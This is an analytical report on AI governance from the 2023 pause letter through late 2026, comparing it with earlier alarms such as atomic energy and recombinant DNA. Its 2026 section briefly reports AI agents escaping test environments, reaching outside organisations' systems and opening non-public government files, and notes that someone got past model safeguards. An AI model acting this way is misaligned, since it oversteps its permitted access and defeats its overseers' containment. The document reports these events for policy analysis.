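On 1 November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on a declaration at Bletchley Park. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) acknowledges a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The governments promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies, which might differ, but the only specific duty they accepted was to meet again.

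The next day a smaller group of governments and companies agreed that models should be tested before and after release, with governments taking part in the tests, according to UKAuthority's *UK government launches AI Safety Institute*. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) does not list China among the participants.

At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including one from China, made the commitment that came nearest to a conditional pause. They promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. Each company would choose its own level and judge whether its models had reached it. Ten governments and the European Union also agreed to link their safety institutes in a network, which first met in San Francisco that November.

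Britain's AI Safety Institute grew out of a taskforce the government announced in April 2023. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, wrote in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023) that the taskforce's mission was to "minimise surprise" from advances in AI. The taskforce began with £100 million, a very large sum for work of this kind. In *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) reported 23 technical researchers in February 2024 and hoped for 50 to 60 by the end of the year. The institute's *Fourth progress report* puts the number at just over 30 in May.

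The institute is part of a government ministry and has no statute of its own. Its researchers try to get a model to do something dangerous, such as help with a cyberattack or give useful advice on making a weapon. These tests resemble inspections, but a company could refuse to take part. techUK (2024), a trade association, explains that the institute does not certify models as safe or unsafe, keeps its methods confidential so that developers cannot prepare for the tests, and lets developers decide whether to release a model.

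The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute during the Bletchley summit and put it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024. It too was created without legislation and had no power over companies. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to new models before release. The British and American institutes published the results of joint tests of an Anthropic model that November and an OpenAI model in December.

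The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific report on advanced AI, chaired by Bengio. Experts from 30 countries helped, and an interim version came out in May 2024. Governments nominated advisers but, unlike at the IPCC, did not approve the text line by line, so the writers could finish in months.

### Europe's draft and the UN's advisers

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT was released. The draft sorted AI systems by use, with strict rules for purposes such as hiring and a ban on a few others. It had no rules for general-purpose models, which people could use for almost anything. Member governments began discussing this gap in 2022, and after ChatGPT it became the hardest part of the negotiations. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for these models with codes of conduct, partly to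 protect European start-ups. They failed, and negotiators reached a deal that December.

The Act became law in August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models applied a year later. Developers must document their models, respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. If a model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, a tenth of the American threshold, its developer must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. An AI Office inside the Commission supervises the developers. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand that a company withdraw a model, but developers do not need permission to release one.

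UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed 39 advisers on AI in October 2023. In their final report, in September 2024, they recommended a scientific panel and a regular dialogue between governments. Governments accepted both recommendations in principle that month. The advisers had decided against proposing an agency like the IAEA for the time being. Their advisory body was temporary, so it does not count as an institution.

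### Demands and outcomes

| Demand in 2023 | Outcome by the end of 2024 | Under way before 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause, or a government moratorium | None | No |
| Extinction risk as a global priority | Recognition of possible catastrophe at Bletchley, and a scientific report | No |
| Agency to license powerful models | None in the United States or Europe | No |
| Tests before release | Two national institutes, with companies' consent, and duties in the EU AI Act | NIST had nearly finished a voluntary guide to managing AI risks |
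| International agency with inspectors | None | No |
| Tracking of large models and computing power | American reporting duty, and notification to the European Commission | No |
| Labels for AI-generated content | Company pledges, and duties in the EU AI Act | Yes, in the EU draft |
| Liability for harm | EU product liability extended to software, including AI | Yes, proposed in 2022 |
| Public money for safety research | £100 million in Britain, much less in the United States | Some research grants |

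The alarm led to new bodies to assess and test AI within a year, but not to a pause or a licensing system. In June 2026 an American order on AI explicitly ruled out licensing, as Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports. Most of Europe's binding rules came from proposals older than ChatGPT, to which negotiators could add clauses. The United States had only a voluntary guide, published in January 2023, so Biden had to improvise with a law from the Korean War.

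China came closest to licensing. Since August 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering most chatbots to the public. About 300 services had registered by the end of 2024. However, the assessment is largely about political content, so it has more to do with censorship than with the fears in the open letters.

### The objection that extinction was a distraction

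The first footnote of the pause letter cites a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors on that paper objected to the letter within days. They argued that talk of all-powerful digital minds distracted from what companies were already doing, such as using people's work without permission, exploiting low-paid workers and spreading synthetic media. Before the Bletchley summit, more than a hundred campaign groups and trade unions complained to Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, that it had marginalised the people AI affected most.

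The Center for AI Safety had already replied in its press release that governments must deal with present harms too, and Marcus had told the Senate that safety research should cover both the short and the long term. Some later evidence supports them. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, showed thousands of Americans and Britons news about AI catastrophe and found that it did not make them less worried about bias or misinformation. But ministers have limited time to divide among risks, and Sunak's summit did concentrate on the most advanced models. The European law is better evidence against the objection, because most of it deals with present uses.

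Other critics suspected the companies' motives. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who had worked at Google, said that large firms were using the fear of extinction to get rules that would burden smaller competitors. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for control of the industry. Meta gave away its models, so it had its own reasons to dislike licences. OpenAI answered that models below a high threshold should need no licence or audit. That exemption would have spared most small firms at first, but not a start-up trying to catch up with OpenAI.

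Nobody introduced licences, so the large firms never got the protection that Ng feared. Their responses to proposed binding rules are more revealing. *Time* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials the year before to keep its general-purpose models out of the strictest category. In 2024 OpenAI opposed a Californian bill that would have made developers of the largest models write and follow safety plans, arguing that such rules should be federal. Anthropic said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Musk supported the bill. The governor vetoed it that September.

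## What lasted from 2023, and what the alarm of 2026 added

By December 2026 Biden's executive order was gone, but most of the other things governments and companies set up in 2023 and 2024 still existed. None is old enough to count as durable, and several had shifted their focus away from safety by the summer of 2026. That summer, AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, got into other organisations' computer systems. The resulting alarm has led to a voluntary accord, a presidential task force and many proposals.

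| Created in 2023 or 2024 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Biden's executive order | Revoked |
| American AI Safety Institute | Renamed twice, and weaker |
| British AI Safety Institute | Renamed, with a narrower remit |
| International summits | Still meeting, with less emphasis on safety |
| International scientific report | Second full edition published in February 2026 |
| Company safety policies | Still written by the companies, but some laws now require them |
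| EU rules for general-purpose models | Strengthened, because officials can now enforce them |

### What replaced the American order

After Trump revoked the order in January 2025, companies no longer had to tell the federal government about their largest models. In September 2025, a year after vetoing the stricter bill, California's governor signed a law that uses Biden's threshold of 10²⁶ operations to define the models it covers. The law requires the largest developers to publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents to the state.

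The federal government now relies on a voluntary process. In August 2026 the White House finalised a framework for testing the most advanced models but had not released the text by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Officials have also used compulsion. In June the government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a report that someone had got around their safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out that the episode left doubts about the evidence for the order and how anyone could have it reviewed. The order had much the same effect as withdrawing a licence, although the government had no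 licensing system.

### The two institutes

Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and told it to concentrate on crime and national security, leaving out bias and freedom of speech. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In autumn 2026, after Trump told officials to call AI "super intelligence", it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The network of national institutes has also dropped "safety" from its name.

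The American centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report in La Nación. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent agency, NIST, now fills in. The centre has also stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

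Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. An earlier report, summarised in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, described a plan to move three senior officials to the White House because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress unwelcome results, while others think being closer to the president might bring the centre influence and money. Both could happen, but either way outsiders will find it hard to trust an assessor that publishes nothing.

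Some of the work continues. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a test of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the centre and released in October. Scale tried it on about 30 models and found that they usually answered even when they identified the information as open to misuse.

No law yet establishes the centre. In June a House committee approved a bill that would do so and authorise its funding (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). The bill is still at an early stage, but if enacted it would make the centre harder to close.

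### Summits, the scientific report and company policies

The summits have continued, but their hosts have shifted the focus away from safety. The meeting at Bletchley Park was an "AI Safety Summit", the one in Paris in February 2025 an "AI Action Summit" and the one in New Delhi a year later an "AI Impact Summit". The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration.

Bengio's scientific report did better. It has kept its original subject, the risks of the most capable systems, through two full editions, published in January 2025 and February 2026, but no treaty or resolution guarantees a third.

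California and the European Union now require the largest developers to have a safety policy, but the companies still decide most of what goes into it. OpenAI, for example, rates its own models against thresholds for "High" and "Critical" danger in cybersecurity. Biometric Update notes that each company also sets its own rules about who may use its most dangerous features. A company can therefore loosen its policy and still obey a law that only requires it to have one, as long as it publishes the change.

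### Europe can now enforce its rules

The EU's rules for general-purpose models have become stronger since 2024. They took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, test models itself and impose fines. Developers of models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters in October that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). She may be too confident, because the Act mainly covers models that a developer puts on the European market, and the summer's incidents happened while companies were still testing their systems, mostly in the United States. Four months of enforcement are also too few to show how the AI Office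 will treat a company that resists.

### The UN's panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the General Assembly set up the scientific panel and the regular dialogue that the UN's advisers had recommended, and limited both to non-military uses of AI. Neither can inspect anyone or impose obligations.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who began three-year terms in February 2026. The Secretary-General proposed them and the General Assembly appointed them, with the United States voting against. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They summarise existing evidence and do no research of their own. Their annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", which means they assess the evidence but leave recommendations to others.

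The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting where governments, companies, researchers and campaigners discuss the panel's findings. It ends with a summary by its co-chairs, so participants don't have to agree to anything. The panel released its Preliminary Report at the first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the report as covering both benefits and risks, with evidence of human rights violations, harm to women and children, and damage to democratic institutions. These subjects are much broader than loss of control over AI, which dominated the news within weeks.

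The General Assembly plans an informal meeting on responsible AI on 15 December, and the second Dialogue is due in May 2027. The panel is less than a year old, so its first full report will be a better test of whether governments use it.

### The summer of 2026

In July, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The UN panel called this "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of how people might lose control of AI. Anthropic reported that its systems had also reached outside organisations during tests. In September, the Australian prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had opened non-public files on a government health statistics site, though a review found it had not reached sensitive personal data. Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department,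 according to MeriTalk (2026).

The alarm of 2026, unlike that of 2023, followed visible failures with named victims, which is much closer to what Birkland meant by a focusing event. The damage was still small compared with that of an oil spill, and no customer was using the agents at the time.

People inside the industry added to the alarm. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Bilal Chughtai, who had worked at Google DeepMind, wrote a few days later that AI might kill everyone and that time to prevent this could be running out. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported him. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Trump dismissed such warnings as "hoaxes". Jensen Huang,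 the head of Nvidia, called them irresponsible.

Of those four executives, only Musk had signed the 2023 pause letter. Their agreement in 2026 matters more than a petition because they run companies that could slow down, though each has a reason to wait for the others. On 1 December, Anthropic and OpenAI published separate posts about this problem. Both said they had already taken costly voluntary steps to delay more advanced models, and asked for common standards so that rivals would have to do the same.

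The two companies want different limits. According to El Balad, an Egyptian news site, Amodei proposed legal limits on the speed of development, to stop models from repeatedly and rapidly improving themselves. He also wanted compulsory risk assessments, tests and audits, with full access for independent evaluators. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman suggested limiting how far AI capability may exceed human ability, and raising that limit as confidence in safety methods grew. A regulator would have trouble enforcing either proposal soon, because Amodei's limit requires a measure of speed and Altman and Brockman's a measure of human control, and neither measure has a generally accepted definition.

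### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump brought technology executives to the White House, where Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Amazon and Microsoft, which had both made the White House pledges of 2023, did not sign.

*Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, lists four layers of control that each company promised to set up.

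1. **Monitoring.** The company tracks its models during training and use, so that they do not hack other systems or help with biological and chemical weapons.
2. **An internal team.** Its staff check that the monitoring works and fix what does not.
3. **An outside auditor.** The auditor independently checks the controls.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors read both sets of findings and make managers correct the faults.

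The accord is more specific than the pledges of 2023, but each company hires its own auditor, and the audit reports go to the company's own board. The accord sets no penalty if the board ignores a bad report, though Trump has called the agreement "morally binding".

Most of these controls do not exist yet. The signatories met US officials on 3 December and set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim" to hold the first board committee meetings by then.

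### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with three other officials, including Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

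The task force has 120 days to recommend how the government should oversee AI. MeriTalk links the deadline to the announcement, which would make it 1 February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) counts from 15 October, when the members adopted their charter, which would make it 12 February.

At that first meeting the members commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biological risks and control of AI models. They did not discuss new laws or rules, but the task force's leaders warned companies that "delayed notification" of incidents would "not be tolerated". One of those leaders, the defence official Emil Michael, is building a system for companies to report breaches and other problems.

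Clayton says the task force is considering making such reports compulsory. This would restore part of what Trump revoked in 2025, although Biden's order asked for test results and this system would mostly collect reports of accidents. The task force only advises the president, so it cannot require the reports itself. Trump would need to find an existing law that allows him to require them, as Biden did, or ask Congress for a new one.

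Other parts of the government already have legal powers. The FTC is investigating several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, and can compel them to produce documents and testimony. The Justice Department has set up a task force under a memorandum of 13 October. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists among its tasks coordinating prosecutions and lawsuits that involve AI. The task force must also protect American leadership in the technology, so it will not always side with whoever complains about an AI company.

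### A standards body that three rivals would pay for

In July Hassabis proposed an American organisation that would test the most powerful systems before release. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules for stockbrokers, examines them and can expel them. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google. The three companies had begun talking before Amodei's call to slow down, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the planned body's reported name.

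Hassabis wanted most of the money to come from the industry, because testing needs expensive computers and people whom AI companies would otherwise hire. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the large American companies of forming a "cartel". He accepts that AI needs rules, but objects to his biggest competitors writing them.

His worry is reasonable, since a body that three companies fund could set tests that only rich companies can afford. The comparison with FINRA also leaves out the source of FINRA's power. American law makes most stockbrokers join it, and a federal agency supervises it and can reject its rules. Without a similar law, a developer that disliked the AI standards could refuse to join and keep selling its models.

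### Appeals for an international framework

On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which 22 leaders signed, including those of Germany, Canada and Australia. The signatories asked for compulsory tests before release and for UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and verify compliance. Five days later Singapore's foreign minister proposed a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration supporting his proposal.

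On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, among them Hinton and Bengio, published an open letter with a narrower demand. They wanted an international body to set standards for containing AI systems capable of cyberattacks and to keep a register of serious incidents, which would eventually become public. In the meantime, they said, developers should initially keep new models disconnected from outside networks and accept independent oversight. Unlike the pause letter, but much like the biologists' letter of 1974, this one set out steps for developers to take in the laboratory immediately.

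Governments and companies both made promises under the "Paris Call" in November. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when something goes wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* counted six governments and ten companies at the start, including OpenAI and Anthropic. By 23 November, President Macron of France said that 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders had joined. He also argued that companies should have to accept the principles before selling in a country. Such a requirement would give the Paris Call some force, but no government has yet adopted one.

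Neither the United States nor China signed the September call, or the Paris call when it launched. Most of the developers these appeals concern are in those two countries.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres made his appeal on 23 November, at a special summit on AI safety in Barbados. He wanted governments to develop a shared framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He formally asked them only "to begin discussions". Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade them.

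The summit's final document asked for more investment in AI for poorer countries, and participants proposed shared regional pools of the chips that AI runs on. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who helped negotiate a UN agreement on digital technology in 2024, told the podcast host Mark Leon Goldberg that many developing countries suspected at the time that talk of AI safety was a way to keep the technology from them. They compared it to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. She sees more agreement on safety now. That agreement may depend on money, and Guterres has so far only proposed a fund to help poorer countries develop their own expertise.

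| | Status in early December 2026 | Legal basis | Funding | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Working | General Assembly resolution | UN support within existing budgets | Assess |
| Global Dialogue | Met once | The same resolution | UN support within existing budgets | Discussion only |
| White House accord | Signed, with most controls still to come | None | The companies | Checks inside each company, with no penalty |
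| Super Intelligence Force | Working | The president's decision | Officials whom other agencies pay | Advise |
| Justice Department task force | Working | Department memorandum | Existing staff | Coordinate cases under existing laws |
| Paris Call | Signed | None | Each signatory bears its own costs | Promises, with no clear enforcement |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Planned | None yet | Mostly the industry, if Hassabis gets his way | Undecided |
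| UN framework or convention | Proposed | None yet | Undecided | Undecided |

### The new Congress

In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress. They take over in January 2027 and plan many bills on AI and data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). The Republican majority had mostly promoted AI and declined to restrict it. In an NBC News exit poll, 65 per cent of Democrats and 39 per cent of Republicans said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote.

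Several demands from 2023 have returned with support from members of Congress. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari wants to pause advanced AI on the first day. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed supports an independent agency with enforcement powers like the Food and Drug Administration's. Senator Maria Cantwell, who will probably chair the committee responsible for technology, has proposed enforceable federal standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports.

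Democrats disagree about how to do this. Some want NIST to set standards, and others would make AI companies get a federal charter, as banks do. They will also have to argue with the companies over liability. A draft bill by Representative Lori Trahan would make developers pay when an AI system causes harm by doing something that would be unlawful if a person did it. Amodei wants liability to depend on fault, so a careful developer could avoid it.

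Trump can veto any bill until January 2029, and he wrote recently that he was "100% in favor" of superintelligence. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate, so they will need Republican support. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* rates bills on children's online safety and chip export controls as the most likely to pass. These have support in both parties but would not create an AI regulator. Committees can start hearings and issue subpoenas without Trump's signature. Senior House Democrats have already asked five developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours.

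## Why some alarms left lasting institutions and others did not

Each of the six alarms led to some demands that succeeded and others that failed. The table pairs one of each.

| Alarm | Demand that succeeded | Demand that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | A civilian Atomic Energy Commission in the United States, which lasted until 1975 | A world authority to own uranium mines and dangerous plants |
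| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | The NIH Guidelines, still in force | A federal law that would also cover private companies |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | INPO, the power companies' own inspectors, still operating | A single administrator in place of the NRC's five commissioners |
| Arms race, early 1980s | Arms talks, which led to a treaty that lasted until 2019 | A freeze on both countries' nuclear arsenals |
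| Climate change, 1988 | The IPCC, still operating | The Toronto target of a 20 per cent cut in emissions by 2005 |
| AI, 2023 | Safety institutes in Britain and the United States, which have survived so far | A six-month pause in training the most powerful models |

Fear can't explain why two demands from the same alarm had different results, since it was the same for both. Comparing different alarms is harder. For example, the biologists' moratorium and the freeze campaign differed in how many people were involved and in whether the Soviet Union had to agree, and either difference might explain why only one left rules behind.

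The match within each pair is only rough. Officials had agreed on the idea of the IPCC before the hot summer of 1988, and the AI institutes came more than seven months after the pause letter.

### The size of the shock

Institutions have not grown in proportion to the harm that prompted them. The two atomic bombs dropped on Japan killed well over 100,000 people, but the plan for a world authority came to nothing. Recombinant DNA had harmed nobody, as far as anyone knew, yet fifty years later laboratories still follow the rules it led to.

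Research on other disasters also finds little connection between the harm they do and the policy changes that follow. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compared the natural disasters that struck 85 countries between 2007 and 2011 with changes in those countries' policies for reducing disaster risk over the next four years. Governments had scored their own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 activities. Scores rose in 63 countries, but neither the number of disasters nor the deaths and economic losses predicted which countries would improve. Countries that had suffered more than usual tended to improve slightly less. Chile and Japan had both been through a few unusually bad years by their own standards, but Chile then reported a large improvement and Japan almost none.

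Self-reported scores are a weak measure, because a government that has just discovered how badly prepared it was may give itself a lower score. Changes in the law are easier to check. Hurka's *Rampage Shootings and Gun Control* compares 17 shootings in Western Europe, 12 of which started a political debate about gun control. In 2001 a man with legally obtained weapons killed 14 people in the regional parliament of Zug, Switzerland, but the country's gun laws did not change as a direct result. In 2006 a man who had also armed himself legally killed a woman and a child in Antwerp, and Belgium soon overhauled its gun law.

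Severity still matters somewhat in Hurka's account. A high death toll and heavy press coverage can start a debate, but so can a party that already cares about the issue, or the timing of an election. How visible the damage is may also matter more than its extent. Birkland contrasts the highly visible damage from the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill with Three Mile Island, which had intangible effects and less concrete political results.

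Defenders of the theory could reply that people learn more from a new technology's first disaster than from familiar events such as floods and shootings. That is possible, but people learned a great deal from Hiroshima and still disagreed about what to do. Even very large events may be losing some influence. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* argues that misinformation and polarisation during COVID-19 made such events less able to draw attention to wider problems.

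### Whether a plan was ready

Kingdon's account implies that a demand should do best if someone has worked out the details before the public takes notice. The IPCC fits this account, as do the NIH Guidelines, which started from the biologists' Asilomar draft.

The theory that alarms leave institutions behind when a plan is ready explains other cases poorly. The army had the first finished bill on atomic energy in 1945, but Congress did not pass it. Forsberg published her call for a nuclear freeze almost two years before the national press paid attention to it, so lack of preparation can hardly explain its failure. The power companies designed INPO only after the Three Mile Island accident, yet they opened it within nine months.

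Nobody had settled how to verify a halt in warhead production, so the freeze could be called unfinished. This is a poor defense of the theory, because one can find a missing detail in any plan that failed. A prepared plan probably helps most when many people have to agree before attention moves on. The power companies could start late because they needed nobody else's permission.

### A host with money and staff

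A new body needs offices and salaries from its first day, and an existing organisation can supply both. NIH supplied them for the recombinant DNA committee, and two UN agencies did so for the IPCC. The AI institutes began inside a British ministry and an American measurement agency. The civilian Atomic Energy Commission had an even better start, because it took over the Manhattan Project's laboratories and plants. By contrast, nobody was in a position to run a pause in AI training or carry out the Toronto target.

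Having a host organization does not fully explain which institutions lasted. The UN Atomic Energy Commission, created in 1946, had a host but lasted only six years. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had none, but its members could pay for it themselves. A host can also lose interest. NIH closed the successor to its recombinant DNA committee in 2025 without a vote in Congress, and the American AI institute is on its third name in about three years.

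Having its own staff may help an institution survive. *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020) tested what predicted the deaths of international organisations, using a stratified random sample of 150 from the years 1815 to 2014. The only significant predictor in their main analysis was whether an organisation had more than 50 permanent staff. Their estimates imply that a large organisation's risk of dying in any given year was between a tenth and a quarter of a small one's. Wars between members and falling national incomes made no significant difference. Treaty clauses meant to help an organisation adapt also had no significant effect overall, which surprised Debre and Dijkstra because governments negotiate such clauses so carefully.

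Debre and Dijkstra think that large staffs resist attempts to close their organisations. They acknowledge that the causation could run the other way, because governments may invest more in organisations they intend to keep.

Debre and Dijkstra had exact staff numbers for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the other 50 had failed. They classed an organisation as small if the literature gave no sign of a sizeable bureaucracy. Some organisations may therefore count as small partly because they failed and left few records.

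The list used for the sample also leaves out bodies that other international organisations created, such as the IPCC. The IPCC has lasted almost forty years with a small secretariat because unpaid scientists write its reports.

### What the regulated parties wanted

Rules should last if they leave the people who have to obey them better off. INPO is the clearest example, because each power company feared an accident at another company's plant. The biologists wanted to get back to work, and preferred guidelines they had helped to write to a federal law. AI companies could let government institutes test their models and still decide for themselves when to release them.

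The demands that failed usually threatened someone's interests more directly. A pause would have delayed every leading AI developer, and the Toronto target would have reduced sales of coal and oil. The freeze would have stopped weapons that both governments wanted.

Support from people in the field does not always determine whether regulation follows. Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own rules on DNA research although many biologists disliked local rules. In 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked for an agency to license powerful AI models but did not get one, though a chief executive may ask for a rule in public without wanting it soon.

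Interests can also change once a rule exists. Biotechnology companies that moved to Cambridge knew that the city required permits, so they have probably had less reason to fight the requirement than the university had in 1977.

### Do only weak bodies last?

The IPCC and the Federation of American Scientists can publish what their procedures allow, but neither can order a government to do anything, so few people would gain much by closing them. Most of the failed demands in the table would have imposed binding limits on somebody. This pattern suggests that having little power may help an institution last, but it doesn't prove that an institution must be powerless to survive.

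The Montreal Protocol has real force. It has required countries to reduce their use of ozone-destroying chemicals since 1989, its members have tightened the limits several times, and every UN member has joined. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also has real force, because inspections back up its ban on the spread of nuclear weapons.

The Montreal Protocol and the Non-Proliferation Treaty both bind their members, but neither required much that the most powerful members were unwilling to give. The Montreal Protocol put most of its costs on a few chemical companies that could sell the substitutes, and since 1991 rich countries have paid into a fund that covers developing countries' costs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five countries best able to undermine it keep their nuclear weapons.

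Weak bodies often close too, because a body that takes little to maintain is also easy to shut down. Carter's committee to oversee nuclear safety closed within about two years, and the advisory group on greenhouse gases held its last meeting after four years.

*What kills international organisations?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2020), the largest study, followed 561 organisations that governments founded between 1815 and 2006. By 2016, 216 of them had ceased to exist. Security organisations were more than twice as likely to close as technical ones, such as scientific and standard-setting bodies, which is some support for keeping a body's task modest. But wars and other shocks were most likely to end organisations that were new, had few members or lacked a central structure, which suggests that a body with a modest task still needs resources.

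One of her examples is similar to the pairs of demands. On 14 November 1936 Germany withdrew from the agreements behind four river commissions. The commissions for the Elbe, the Oder and the Danube never met again, but the one for the Rhine still operates.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni considers outside shocks a leading cause of organisations' deaths, whereas Debre and Dijkstra found no significant effect from wars between members. They were measuring different things, since a dispute between two members is much smaller than a world war or the end of an empire, when deaths rose sharply. Both results could be right if great upheavals largely determine when organisations die, and size and structure help determine which ones do.

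By her figures, passing a ten-year test also guarantees little. An organisation's risk of death remains high for about thirty years and levels off only after fifty. In an earlier version of the data, only 47 of 218 deaths came within ten years of an organisation's founding. The Atomic Energy Commission lasted 28 years and the INF Treaty 31, so both would have looked durable by this test for most of their lives.

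### Who could say no

A demand succeeds if no one with the power to block it uses that power. This explanation fits all six pairs of demands. Civilian control of atomic energy needed the approval of Congress and the president, while a world authority also needed Stalin's. NIH could issue guidelines itself, but a federal law had to pass both houses of Congress. The power companies could found INPO without Carter's approval, but replacing the NRC's commissioners with a single administrator required it, and he refused.

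Explaining failed demands by a lack of consent may only restate the result, because any demand that failed must have lacked somebody's consent. The explanation becomes useful if we can predict who will refuse, and sometimes we can. Stalin was already committed to building a bomb in 1946, and the US Senate had made its objections to a treaty like Kyoto's clear before negotiators finished it. But few people in 1983 could have foreseen that a new Soviet leader would sign a missile treaty four years later.

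The climate convention of 1992 is the strongest reason to doubt that consent is enough. Nearly every government accepted it, including the American one, largely because it set no binding emissions target. Removing the terms that opponents dislike can win their agreement, but it may leave little of value in the treaty.

Governments can also withdraw their consent later. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* reports that an organisation is more likely to die when a larger share of its members leave. However, organisations tend to survive when a region's dominant power leaves, and many such powers come back, often after reforms. This is mildly encouraging for the climate bodies that the United States is leaving, but the data end in 2015, and few countries have paid as large a share of an organisation's budget as the United States. The INF Treaty was more fragile because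 it had essentially two sides and could not continue if either left.

Needing a legislature's approval makes an institution harder to create, but it may also make it harder to abolish. Biden created the duty to report large AI models by executive order, and Trump ended it the same way, without a vote in Congress. A law takes longer to pass, but its opponents then need a majority to repeal it. Even so, the NIH Guidelines have lasted fifty years without a statute of their own, so an institution can survive without that protection if nobody in charge much wants to remove it.

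### Surviving without having much effect

An organisation can survive and do almost nothing. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) classified about 52 per cent of international economic organisations from 1950 onwards as alive and functioning, 10 per cent as essentially dead, and the other 38 per cent as "zombies", which still existed but did little. The active organisations were more likely to have secretariats that could attract talented staff and make policy with some independence. In a policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray recommends comparing an organisation's meetings and activities with its own past record to help detect stagnation or decline.

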